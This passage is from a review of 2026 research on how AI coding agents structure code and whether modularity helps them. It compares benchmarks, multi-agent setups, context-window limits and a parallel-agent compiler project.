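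This doesn't show that the agent needed modules. It worked only partly on its own, so a person may have chosen the blocks, and it had learned from a great deal of human engineering. Nagulu's transmitter and the layouts found by search also had different tasks, so we can't tell whether using familiar blocks reduced performance, or by how much.

But a designer that reasons may behave differently from a blind search. Thompson's program could exploit effects that nobody understood because it tested about 250,000 circuits and never had to predict how one would behave. A designer that can run only a few tests has to predict how its designs will behave, which is easier when parts have simple descriptions and limited interactions. A larger memory or faster simulations would weaken this pressure toward modularity by allowing more complicated predictions or more tests.

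An AI agent could also combine the two methods by arranging a transmitter in familiar blocks, then running a search to design the metal structures that connect them. People could follow the block diagram but might need the agent's help to understand the connecting structures.

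## The structure of code written by AI agents

The bounded-cognition explanation predicts that a coding agent will divide a small program less than a person would, because the agent can often take in the whole program at once. In 2026, several research groups measured the structure of the code that agents write.

Most of their measures are calculated from the source code without running it. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a piece of code. A function with no branches has one path, and each "if" or loop adds another. Duplication is the share of lines that repeat code elsewhere in the program. Coupling is measured by counting how many other parts each part depends on, or by finding troublesome patterns, such as two parts that depend on each other. Programmers call these patterns smells, or architectural smells if they involve dependencies between large parts.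 Only coupling bears directly on modularity, while the other measures show how complicated and repetitive the code is.

### Agents that extend their own programs

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 36 programming problems whose requirements grow over three to eight stages. In one, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for given text. The tool must then support JavaScript and C++, match patterns in the structure of code, correct what it finds, and finally support three more languages. The requirements describe only what the program must do, and the agent never sees the tests. At each stage the agent gets the new requirements and its own program from the previous stage, but no record of its earlier reasoning. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into its first version therefore has to deal with them itself later.

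The main measure, structural erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. Each function has a "mass",

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code),

and erosion is the mass of all functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and ten functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 20 × 10 = 200, and the small ones have 4 × 5 = 20 each, so erosion is 200/400 = 0.5. If a programmer cut the large function into five simple pieces, erosion would fall to zero, even if the pieces shared so many variables that nobody could change one alone. Erosion therefore shows whether an agent writes large, complicated functions, but not how strongly the functions are coupled.

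None of the fifteen models tested passed every test at every stage of any problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of the 196 stages. Erosion rose during 77% of the runs, and the average number of highly complex functions per program went from 3.6 to 23.7. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. By the end, it handled seven command-line options with seven copies of the same pair of branches, so anyone changing how options work would have to edit every copy.

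Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' programs with 473 Python projects from the code-sharing site GitHub. They defined verbosity as the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 wasteful patterns.

| | Agents' programs | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share in which erosion rose over time | 77% | 53% |
| Typical rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |

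Popular projects were no less eroded than hobby projects, so choosing polished human code doesn't explain the gap. But the people and the agents were writing different programs. Each agent step added a whole new feature, whereas each step in a human project's history ran from one randomly sampled change to the next. The last row especially would be more convincing if human programmers had worked through the same 36 problems.

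The agents could also write much less eroded code when asked. With a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid, GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human average. Its memory was the same with either prompt, so memory alone can't explain the higher erosion. But the share of stages at which GPT 5.5 passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. The prompt did little to stop erosion from rising in later stages, except with GPT 5.4.

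Erosion hardly predicted an agent's pass rate at the next stage (correlation −0.018). Agents spent slightly more on the next stage when the program was more eroded (0.167). Program length predicted both pass rate (−0.212) and cost (0.502) better. Large, complicated functions may matter less to agents than programmers would expect. Alternatively, eight stages may be too few for the damage to show, or erosion may be a poor measure of what makes a program hard to extend.

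### Whether more capable models write more coupled code

In a review of earlier research, *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) reports that more capable models tend to write more bloated and coupled code. This claim comes from *AI-Generated Smells* (Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby, 2026), but neither of the two experiments in that paper shows that capability increases coupling.

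The claim about bloat is based on the first experiment, in which five models solved 90 programming-contest problems. Qwen Coder 480B, one of the largest, wrote 11 methods that exceeded the recommended length. A smaller Qwen model wrote seven, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote five, another model wrote two, and the last wrote none. A sample of human solutions contained one such method. Zhu and colleagues point out that on the hardest problems the weaker models often wrote short programs that didn't come close to a solution, so some of the extra length reflects a more serious attempt.

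When the prompt included coding standards and an example, Qwen Coder 480B's count rose to 13. The paper concludes that prompting doesn't help, but the same prompt also included an instruction to put the core logic inside a single method, which seems likely to produce long methods.

The contest problems provided no usable evidence about coupling. Zhu and colleagues set aside the two relevant measures because of false alarms, including one triggered by Python's ordinary command for counting through a loop. Their evidence on coupling comes from the second experiment, in which Qwen Coder 480B wrote 20 programs using MetaGPT, a system that gives copies of a model roles such as architect and engineer. Because that experiment used only one model, it provides no comparison between more and less capable models.

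In early trials by Zhu and colleagues, the agents often produced one long script or put most of the logic in a single class, so the researchers told them to modularise. The agents then divided the code into files but scattered related functions among them, which the researchers call a "modular mirage". The number of architectural smells rose closely with program length, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The researchers take this as a sign that agents lose control of larger designs. However, a longer program has more places for a smell to occur, so the total would tend to rise even if code quality stayed the same.

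### Agents in established projects

Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, studied agents that joined projects people had already organised. They matched 74 Java projects in which traces of a coding agent had appeared, such as an instruction file for Claude Code, with 77 similar projects without such traces. For each project they examined the six months before and after adoption. They compared the adopters' code with what they would have expected from the trends in the other projects.

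Larsen and Moghaddam counted four architectural smells: parts that depend on one another in a loop, packages that depend on less stable packages, components with very many dependencies in both directions, and oversized packages. After adoption, projects had 12.8% more code than expected but only 1.1% more smells, which was not a significant difference. Standard coupling measures didn't change significantly either. Smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7%, but Larsen and Moghaddam warn against reading this as an improvement, because the rate fell through growth in code rather than a drop in the number of smells.

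The 95% confidence interval for the change in smells runs from about −8% to +11%, which rules out a collapse in structure but not a modest decline. The traces also don't show how much of the new code agents wrote, and six months is a short time in the life of a large program.

An earlier study found that code complexity rose 41% in 806 projects that adopted Cursor, a programming tool with a built-in agent. The code also grew by almost 29%, which may explain part of the increase. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest, but have not tested, that agents write more complicated code inside modules while respecting the boundaries between them. This is roughly what bounded cognition predicts for a designer with a larger memory. But people had set those boundaries before the projects adopted agents, so the agents may only have been adding code within an existing structure.

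People also tell agents where the boundaries are. Ghimire and Damian collected 184 dependency rules from instruction files written for agents, such as one that browser code must never import server code. Among 7,480 later changes to the code, 0.29% of those made with an agent's help broke a rule, compared with 0.16% of the others. There were only 14 breaks, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Other researchers they cite found that about two-thirds of instruction files describe the project's architecture.

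### Building on code by agents and by people

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026), Patel, Hou and colleagues tested whether agents have more trouble changing code that agents wrote than code that humans wrote. They took 1,377 tasks from existing collections and deleted the bodies of a few functions in each program, leaving the functions' names and inputs. An agent rewrote the missing code, and the researchers kept only versions that passed the tests for the original behaviour. A fresh run of the agent then had to fix a bug or add a feature, starting from either the agent's version or the human original.

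Across four models and four collections of tasks, agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of 16 comparisons, better in three and the same in one. GLM 4.7 had the largest drop, 13.1 percentage points, from 45.2% of tasks to 32.0%. Some other large differences mean little because they come from a collection with only 16 tasks that the researchers could compare across all the models.

Patel and colleagues looked at 405 cases in which an agent succeeded with either the human-written code or an agent's rewrite of it, but not both. Differences in complexity or length did not predict which version the agent would succeed with. Changes in how the code checked its inputs or handled errors raised the odds that it would succeed only with the human version by a factor of 1.83. For instance, the rewrite might return an empty value where the human code reported an error. Even so, the researchers could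 trace only about a fifth of the failures on agent-written code to such a change.

The human versions may also have had an unfair advantage. People wrote the later tests for programs that contained the human code, so those tests may depend on details of its behaviour that the earlier tests didn't check. This would make agent-written code look harder to maintain when it only behaved differently. The experiment provides little evidence about modularity, because people had already decided what the functions were and how they connected.

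### Why the findings differ

| Study | What the agents did | Who chose the main divisions | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orlanski and colleagues | Built programs from nothing in several stages | Agents | Complexity in the largest functions | Usually rose |
| Zhu and colleagues, second experiment | Built 20 programs from nothing | Agents, told to modularise | Number of smells | Rose with program length |
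| Larsen and Moghaddam | Contributed to established projects | Mostly people | Dependencies between classes and packages | No clear change |
| Patel and colleagues | Rewrote missing functions | People | Success of the next change | Usually lower on agent-written code |

Most of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in tasks and measures. For example, an agent can add a 240-line function to a well-organised Java project without creating any new loops between packages. This would increase erosion but leave the count of architectural smells unchanged.

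The models also differed, but the differences don't support a general rule about capability. In Orlanski and colleagues' tests, erosion fell from 0.73 to 0.49 over four successive GPT models but rose from 0.70 to 0.76 over three successive Opus models. In another test, *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), newer agents working alone also moved closer to human structure. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote one file where GPT-6.1 Sol wrote 21. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five coding agents' contributions to real projects and found statistically clear but mostly small differences in structure. It concludes that "agent code" isn't a single population.

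None of the four studies in the table compared the coupling in programs that several models wrote from scratch. Such a comparison would be the most direct evidence of how AI designers structure code when the choice is theirs.

### How the arrangement of agents changes the code

The same model can write quite different code depending on how developers arrange the agents around it. In *How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Ashrafi (2026) tested GPT-4o and its cheaper version, GPT-4o mini, on the 164 short Python problems in the HumanEval test. Each model worked in six arrangements. The simplest was a coder alone, and the others added some combination of an analyst that plans before the coder starts, a tester that criticises the code without running it, and a debugger that runs the code and repairs it. Every arrangement attempted every problem, so Ashrafi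 could compare them problem by problem.

Three of the six arrangements produced short programs, with a median of five lines from GPT-4o: the coder alone, the debugger arrangement, and the analyst and coder with a debugger. The other three, which all had an analyst, produced a median of eight lines, and their programs had 33% to 44% higher cyclomatic complexity on average. The longer programs were no more accurate, and the two highest scores came from the group with shorter ones. To find the largest number in a list, GPT-4o mini wrote two lines in each of the first three arrangements. In the other three it wrote ten, which included checks for the type of each item and for an empty list, and a loop that did what a built-in Python command already does.

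With a debugger added, the analyst and coder produced the two-line program instead of the ten-line one. Ashrafi thinks adding the debugger simplified the code, but some other difference between the arrangements, perhaps in the coder's instructions, seems a more likely cause. The debugger was used only when a program failed some sample tests, and the ten-line program was correct, so the debugger should have left it unchanged.

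The main result doesn't depend on that explanation. The code became about 50% longer even though the model and its context window stayed the same. So if an AI agent writes complicated code, we can't conclude that its large memory is the reason. But the programs were too short to have modules, so the experiment doesn't show whether the arrangement of agents also affects how they divide a large system.

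### Imitation, rewards and reviewers

Models learn to program largely from human code, so they may divide programs into functions and files because people do. Their faults resemble human ones too. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) reports that the most common kinds of smell in human code were also the most common in code from language models, although the models' code had more smells overall. Thoughtworks' *Architecture drift reduction with LLMs* (2026), a note from a software consultancy, warns that agents also copy the patterns of the project they are working on, including bad ones. Copying good patterns could likewise explain the stable structure of Larsen and Moghaddam's Java projects. The modular mirage, where files are separate but related functions are scattered, also suggests that models have learned what modules look like but have faced little pressure to make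 them useful.

The way coding agents are trained is an equally plausible cause of tangled code, unrelated to memory. After learning from human code, agents usually get further training in which they attempt tasks and receive rewards. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) says that a standard method is to give a reward only if the code passes all the tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) says that developers widely consider passing or failing a set of tests to be the most reliable reward for such tasks.

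A badly organised program can pass the same tests of behaviour as a well-organised one. In an example from *Needle in the Repo* (2026), agents had to make an addition function work with several types of number. One solution, a separate copy of the function for each type, passed every test. If training ends once the tests pass, the agent never has to add the next type, so it gains nothing from making that easier. Parnas's argument for modules, which rests on change, then doesn't apply to the agent, whatever the size of its memory. Kashtan and Alon's circuits, which also had to satisfy only a fixed goal, were not modular either.

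Programmers and their tools may now be reorganising code less. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of AI-written code, cites an analysis by the company GitClear that found a growing share of copied lines and a shrinking share of moved lines. Moving code is part of the step that Flint calls factorization. But the analysis covers code by people and AI together, so it can't show how much of the change is due to agents.

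In *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026), a tool measured the complexity of the functions an agent had just changed and reported it before the agent continued. With this feedback, agents wrote structurally simpler code that worked just as well. This suggests that feedback can change agents' default tendency to write large single files. However, the improvement may be smaller than it appears, because an agent can lower its complexity score by splitting a function into pieces that still depend on one another.

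Researchers could isolate the effect of memory by shrinking a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, while keeping its training and instructions the same. If the bounded-cognition explanation is right, the model should then build smaller modules. Comparing two commercial models can't isolate this effect, because they differ in training as well as memory.

Human readers also influence what agents write. *Not All Agents Are Equal* found that typical contributions from Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor included comments, which explain code without affecting how it runs, while typical contributions from Codex, Devin and people had none. The comments might be for human reviewers, or for an agent that returns to the code with no memory of writing it. Reviewers in established projects can also reject changes they find too tangled. In Orlanski and colleagues' test, nobody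 reviewed the code between stages, which may partly explain why those programs deteriorated while the Java projects did not.

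## Experiments on whether modular structure helps AI agents

A coding agent can read a file in seconds and take in far more text at once than a person can, so it might work as well on a tangled program as on a modular one. That depends partly on how large its working memory is in practice.

### How much an agent can keep in view

The size of a context window, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), is only an upper limit on how much text a model will use well.

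*Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 100 proposals for large changes to existing software. The programs averaged 2.4 million lines, or perhaps 24 million tokens at ten tokens a line. Claude Opus 5, using the coding tool Claude Code, averaged 166 turns and 17.7 million tokens read per task, or about 107,000 tokens per turn. Even if all of those tokens had been code, it would have had less than half a percent of the program in view at a time.

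The agent generated only 151,500 tokens per task, so it read more than 100 tokens for each one it wrote. Much of this was probably rereading, because a model takes in the whole conversation again at every turn. If each of *N* turns adds *k* tokens to the conversation, the total reading is

*k* × *N*(*N* + 1)/2.

By this formula, 17.7 million tokens over 166 turns means about 1,300 new tokens per turn and a final conversation of about 210,000 tokens. Ten sessions, each a tenth as long, would need about a tenth as much reading in total. An agent therefore has a reason to divide its work even when everything fits in its context window. But dividing the work saves reading only if each session can do its part without the details of the others, which usually requires modules.

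Providers reduce this cost by charging less for text they have recently processed. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, by Zhiheng Lyu, Chengyu Yin and Lingming Zhang, gives the list prices for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as $4 per million new tokens, $0.40 per million repeated tokens and $20 per million generated tokens. At those prices, 17.7 million repeated tokens would cost $7.08, more than twice the $3.03 for generating 151,500 tokens. Prices rise for requests longer than 272,000 tokens, so filling a window larger than that can be uneconomical.

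The best agents in Peng and colleagues' test completed 14% of the tasks, and a major reason for failure was that they didn't find all the code that needed changing. When the researchers gave three agents a specification of the interfaces and a list of files based on the human solution, success rates rose by 16 to 22 percentage points, to at most 34%. The list revealed part of the answer, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the interfaces. But finding the right code in a large program is evidently still hard for agents, and a clear division into modules might make it easier.

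### One agent or several

Lyu and colleagues tested whether an agent builds better programs when it can delegate. Their agents used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to rebuild whole programs, and the researchers scored the results with tests the agents never saw. For some tasks the agent had only a written description of a software library. For others it also had a copy of the original program, which it could run but not read. The agent either worked alone or could start up to 20 subagents, which worked on the same project in parallel but in separate conversations.

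| Tasks (30 of each kind) | Model | Tests passed, one agent | Tests passed, with subagents | Cost with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libraries from a description | GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | 3.8 times |
| Programs with a runnable original | GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 times |
| Programs with a runnable original | GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | 3.1 times |
| Programs with a runnable original | GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | 2.6 times |

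Subagents thus added about 1 to 5 percentage points, and at equal cost a single agent did as well or better. The gains are also small compared with chance variation, since a task's score changed by about 7 points on average when the researchers ran the same set-up twice with GPT-5.6 Sol. More than half of the largest gain, which was with GPT-6.1 Sol, came from one program on which the single agent scored 13% and the team scored 88%.

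Most of the subagents investigated how the original program behaved instead of building modules. In one set of 30 runs with a runnable original, GPT-5.6 Sol started 331 subagents, and only two of them wrote any of the program's code. On 16 hard tasks, delegation raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 8.8 points. A lone agent gained 6.7 points, at much lower cost, from one added sentence telling it to try out everything the original could do before writing code. GPT-6.1 Sol worked longer before stopping, and delegation raised its score by only 2.8 points, while the extra sentence didn't help. The overall gain from subagents is therefore weak evidence about modularity.

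How quickly the scores rose is more informative. On the library tasks, where the tests check each module separately, teams had passed 47% of the tests after five minutes, compared with 17% for lone agents. On the other tasks, the tests run the whole program, so none can pass until a file connects the parts. Teams had no early lead there because they wrote this file later, at a median of 11.6 minutes compared with 9.0 for lone agents. Dividing the work produced early results only where each finished part counted by itself, as each dial does in Simon's safe when the dials click separately.

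### Starting again with an empty conversation

Lyu and colleagues also tested whether long conversations hold agents back. They chose three hard tasks: delta, which shows the differences between versions of a file; lightningcss, which compresses the style sheets of web pages; and solar, which translates programs written in Solidity. On each task, a lone agent worked for 8 to 12 hours, and two sessions then continued from its code. One kept its conversation, which the tool summarised whenever it grew too long. The other lost its conversation every three hours and resumed from the code and any notes in the project.

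The researchers did this with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol on all three tasks, and the fresh sessions were ahead over the first hour in all six comparisons. The lead was only 0.3 to 0.7 points with GPT-5.6 Sol. The final scores were close in five of the comparisons.

The exception was delta with GPT-6.1 Sol. The lone agent's code passed 776 of 949 tests when the sessions split. Over the next hour, the session that kept its conversation compared its program with the original 55 times, and 52 of those comparisons were about how code in different languages was coloured. Only one of the 173 failing tests concerned colouring, and the session passed no new tests. One fresh session tried 37 different features and passed 19 more tests, and another tried 22 and passed 48 more.

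A lack of space in the context window doesn't seem to have been the cause. In a similar run, GPT-5.6 Sol's conversation was summarised 15 times, and each summary recorded exactly which case the agent was working on. The agent kept returning to that kind of case while whole features still failed. A larger window would have preserved more of the same history. So a larger memory can make an agent less effective if the agent doesn't use it well, although the clearest example is a single run on one task.

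If developers respond by clearing conversations more often, agents will have to rely more on what they can learn from the code. This would give them a reason to write modular code with clear interfaces, no matter how large their context windows are.

### Whether the modules helped

Fresh sessions didn't fully explain the team's advantage. On delta with GPT-5.6 Sol, every lone-agent run, with or without restarts, stayed 5.5 to 8.7 points behind the team at equal cost. Lyu and colleagues therefore compared the structure of the code. The figures below are medians over delta, lightningcss and solar, at equal cost.

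| Version of the program | Files | Lines per file | Lines of code | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol alone | 1 | 4,193 | 4,193 | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with subagents | 20 | 1,217 | 11,418 | 77.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol alone | 21 | 397 | 8,341 | 92.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol with subagents | 26 | 597 | 16,130 | 94.0% |
| Original | 99 | 273 | 27,030 | 100% |

Teams wrote more files than lone agents, as Conway's law would predict. The lone agents' rise from one file to 21 came from lightningcss and solar. On delta, both models kept nearly all the code in one file when working alone. The original programs had 99 files, but they were also much longer, and GPT-6.1 Sol's files were not much larger than theirs.

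GPT-6.1 Sol probably does not have a smaller working memory than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the bounded-cognition explanation alone would not predict this change. Differences in training are a more plausible cause. The change also depends on how long the agent works. In shorter runs on 20 tasks, which ended when the agent decided it had finished, the median number of files rose only from one to three. By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 13 to 25 files when it worked alone in Claude Code.

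Delta was the only task where the team finished clearly ahead with both models. Working alone, GPT-5.6 Sol put all 7,728 lines of code in one file and passed 75% of the tests. The team wrote 22 files and had passed 84% by the time it had spent as much as the lone agent. Lone agents did write modules on lightningcss and solar with GPT-6.1 Sol, and there the team was either slightly ahead or behind. But GPT-5.6 Sol, working alone, also wrote lightningcss as one file and still did about as well as the team.

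The researchers did not assign agents to write modular or tangled code, so something else about the teams could explain their lead. For these long runs, they also told the teams to divide the program into modules and have each subagent test its own part. In a separate check on delta, a lone agent with the same instruction but no subagents averaged 57.6% after four hours, compared with 54.1% without the instruction and 67.9% for teams. The instruction therefore accounts for at most about a quarter of the lead, although these scores don't show how closely the lone agent followed it.

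Across the 20 shorter tasks, the team's score advantage barely correlated with how many more files it wrote (0.10) and correlated more with how many more lines it wrote (0.37). This is a reason to doubt that modules were the main cause of the advantage, but file count is a crude measure of modularity, since a program can have many files that all depend on one another.

### Errors where the parts meet

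Scores sometimes fell suddenly during the long runs, often because an agent had edited code that every input passes through. Usually the agent had added an error check that rejected valid inputs other features needed. Such edits caused 15 of the 22 drops that Lyu and colleagues could explain in the teams' programs, and 15 of the 27 they could explain in the lone agents' programs.

On solar, the main agent of a GPT-5.6 Sol team added a check that rejected any quoted text followed by a line break. In Solidity, every line that imports another file looks like that. The agent ran 27 checks after the edit, but they all used one-line programs, so none revealed the mistake. The team finished at 46% and the lone agent at 66%, although much of that gap came from tests the team had never passed.

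Another example came from an extra task, writing an interpreter for the programming language Lua. The main agent kept the core and gave each of nine subagents one standard library. Two of the libraries needed access to the core's record of which functions were running, but no agent had provided it. The team scored 90.1%, while a lone agent that wrote everything in one file scored 94.5%. Of the 76 tests that only the lone agent passed, 69 involved the record of running functions. The team's modules may each have been reasonable, but its interface left out something they needed, which can happen when designers choose the boundaries before they know all the dependencies.

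Teams can also have trouble with code that isn't modular. In one run, a new team took over delta, which a lone agent had written as a single file of 7,455 lines. The main agent merged a subagent's changes into that file without resolving the conflicts between the two versions, so the program no longer compiled. Two of the 30 long team runs ended with a program that would not compile, compared with none of the 38 lone-agent runs.

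### Giving agents a modular design

Two experiments gave agents a structure to follow. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (Canedo, 2026) had six models build a small task-management program to the same modular design. The design had a part that received web requests, five services that each kept their own data, and an "event bus" that passed messages between the services, which could not call one another directly.

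Canedo varied only the format of the design given to the models, which was either ordinary prose or one of four more structured formats, such as diagrams or code that listed every module's functions with their inputs and outputs. Canedo ran three trials of each combination, 90 in all, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the programs out of ten.

| Model | Score with prose | Score with the best other format | Difference |
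|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.42 | 8.50 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 | 7.33 | 7.50 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.08 | 6.92 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.75 | 6.83 | 1.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.83 | 6.92 | 1.09 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.58 | 7.25 | 1.67 |

The weaker models gained most, though picking the best of four formats after only three trials each probably exaggerates the differences. An automatic count of how many of the 25 required kinds of web request each program had code for gives clearer evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote code for only a third of them when it worked from prose, but for all of them when it had the interfaces as code. The stronger models covered all 25 either way.

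This agrees with the bounded-cognition explanation, because a more capable designer needed a precise interface less. But the list of functions may have worked mainly as a checklist, which would help a forgetful agent even if the program had no modules. All the models also built the same modular design, so the 90 trials can't show whether a tangled design would have been harder.

Three further trials address that question more directly. Sonnet 4.6 received the same list of features without a design, and its average score fell from 8.42 to 5.08. Much of this fall was inevitable because half of the marks were for following the design, which the agent had not seen. The agent still covered all 25 kinds of request, produced a working demonstration and used nearly the same number of tokens as with the prose design. None of the three programs had an event bus, and Canedo describes them as a flat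 set of functions that shared one data store. On a program this small, a capable agent therefore chose less separation, with no noticeable disadvantage. The trials did not require it to change the program afterwards, when separation would have been more useful.

### Whether imposed structure causes errors

Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), in *Constraint decay*, found that structural requirements can make coding agents perform worse. Their agents built the server side of a publishing website, with functions for users, articles and comments. The number of structural requirements varied, but the required behaviour was always the same and was tested by 291 automatic checks. Eight combinations of a model and an agent tool passed more than half of the checks when there were no structural requirements. When all the requirements applied, the average pass rate of these eight was 30 percentage points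 lower.

Only one of the requirements was about modularity. Agents had to divide the program into four layers, with dependencies running in one direction. Dente and colleagues separated the requirements' effects by comparing pairs of tasks that differed in a single requirement.

| Added requirement | Average change in checks passed |
|---|---|
| Four separate layers | −9.1 points |
| The SQLite database | −14.3 points |
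| The PostgreSQL database | −19.3 points |
| A particular library for using the database | −0.6 or −1.5 points, depending on the library |

Most of the loss therefore came from databases. Using a database adds work as well as structure, because the program has to send it correct queries. Faulty queries and crashes in the database code were among the most common errors. Canedo's program kept all its data in memory, which may be one reason its structural rules seemed to do so little harm. The test was also much easier, since it counted the kinds of request the agent had covered rather than checking the program's behaviour.

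The 9-point loss from adding the layers could reflect the difficulty of writing modular code or of following a structure that somebody else chose. If modular code were simply harder to write, we would expect most agents to lose a similar amount. But on a smaller set of tasks, adding only the layers raised MiniMax-M2.5's score by 4 points with one agent tool and 1 point with another, while GPT-5.2's score fell by 29 points. Each figure is based on only 12 runs per condition, so some of the difference is chance.

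Agents also struggled with unfamiliar or unstated conventions. They had to build on one of eight web frameworks, which are ready-made foundations for such programs. Three models averaged 51% with Express but only 19% with Hono, although programmers use the two in much the same way. Hono needs an extra connecting piece to run on the system used in the experiment, and Dente and colleagues suggest that examples of this may be rare in training data. Agents also did worse on average with frameworks that rely on many implicit conventions than with those where the programmer spells everything out. It is therefore plausible that much of the loss from the layers also came from having to follow an imposed structure, but the experiment can't confirm this because no agent had to follow layers it had designed itself. Researchers could test it by having every agent design its own layers, then having half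 of them implement their own design and the other half implement another agent's.

The experiment also measured the drawbacks of the layers but left little chance for their benefits to appear, because the agents only had to build the program once. Dente and colleagues did have agents add missing features to existing layered programs, and only GPT-5.2 completed more than half of the tasks. However, there were no versions of those programs without layers for comparison.

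### Modules in machine-learning research

*MARS* (Chen, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that makes agents divide their code into modules, and tests what happens without that step. The system enters machine-learning competitions, where it has 24 hours to write a program that trains a model to make predictions from data. One agent writes a plan, another divides the plan into modules, and a third writes and tests each module before connecting them with a main script. The system can then improve the program by editing only particular files.

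On 22 of the easier competitions, MARS did worse when the researchers removed the step that divides the plan. The best programs averaged 475 lines in a single file without that step, compared with 1,104 lines in 6.7 files (about 165 lines per file) with it.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing modularity directly, because the rest of the system stayed the same. But the step changes several things at once. Spreading the code over several files avoids the limit on how much text a model can generate in one reply, which may be why the modular programs were more than twice as long. The agent also tests each module separately, so it gets signs of progress before the whole program works. A single script that was allowed to be longer and was tested more often might do nearly as well.

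Some of the benefit probably doesn't depend on memory. Training a model can take hours, and an agent that changes several things at once can't easily tell which change improved the result. An agent can also reuse a data-loading module that has already passed its tests, instead of rewriting and checking that code in the next version. These are good reasons to use modules in any work where tests are slow.

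People would recognise most of the modules. In one competition to detect an eye disease in photographs, the agent named its files "dataset", "model", "engine" and "utils", all common names in human machine-learning code. It had presumably learned from such code, so its choices don't show how it would divide a kind of problem that people had never divided before.

### Sixteen copies of one model

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler. He writes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the agents worked on shared code without active human supervision. They needed nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 to write 100,000 lines. The compiler can build version 6.9 of Linux for three types of processor.

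The agents had the same training and abilities, but each has access only to what is in its own conversation. If one agent is changing how the compiler represents a loop, another agent writing code to optimise loops won't have that information unless the first records the change or sends a message. With 16 agents, 120 pairs might have to exchange this kind of information. A clear interface reduces this need because most changes inside a module then don't affect agents working on other modules. Even a single agent would have some need for interfaces if it worked through 2,000 separate sessions.

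Copies of the same model might guess each other's choices better than people could, but small differences add up. If two copies independently made the same choice 99% of the time, they would agree on all 100 choices in an interface only 37% of the time. In one of Lyu and colleagues' runs on solar, a GPT-6.1 Sol subagent called a module written by another GPT-6.1 Sol subagent with an input that the module didn't accept. The mistake made 34 tests fail, and a third subagent fixed it 80 minutes later.

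InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) reports that the agents coordinated their changes through the shared project. A compiler is a favourable case because textbooks already explain how to divide one into stages, and the agents could compare their results with those of GCC, a widely used compiler. The project shows that agents can divide a large program successfully, but not how much they gained by doing so, because nobody had a single agent attempt the same project.

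The compiler engineer Chris Lattner reviewed the agents' code. According to Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner was generally impressed, and one of his points was that good software depends on judgment, communication and clear abstraction, which AI has made more important. His review shows that a human expert could understand at least a good part of the agents' code, though few readers know compilers as well as he does.

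### What a larger memory would change

None of these experiments varied the size of a model's context window, so we can only infer its effects. A larger window would most clearly help agents find code. An agent that could reliably take in all 24 million tokens of a large program would have much less need for a list of files, and perhaps for module boundaries to guide its search. Precise descriptions of interfaces would probably matter less too, since the strongest of Canedo's models already did well without them. A larger window would not by itself remove the separate limit on how much a model can write in one reply.

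A larger memory would also let one agent do work that now requires several, which would avoid mistakes like the missing connection in the Lua program. It would not help a team in the same way, because a subagent can't have in its memory a function that another subagent hasn't written yet. As long as developers run agents in parallel to save time, the agents will need to agree on interfaces.

More memory would do little to reduce the cost of rereading. At the same price per token, an agent that kept ten times as much text in view would cost ten times as much at every turn. More memory might not have helped the agent that spent an hour on the colouring of code, either. It might have helped with the faulty check on solar, if the agent had then thought of lines that import other files. But an agent that remembers such lines must still run a program containing one to be sure the program works.

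Researchers could also test whether modules help a model by varying its context window. The model would make the same changes to a modular and a tangled version of one program, with a small window and with a large one. If modules help mainly because memory is limited, their advantage should shrink as the window grows. If the advantage stayed about the same, it would have to come from something else, such as easier testing.
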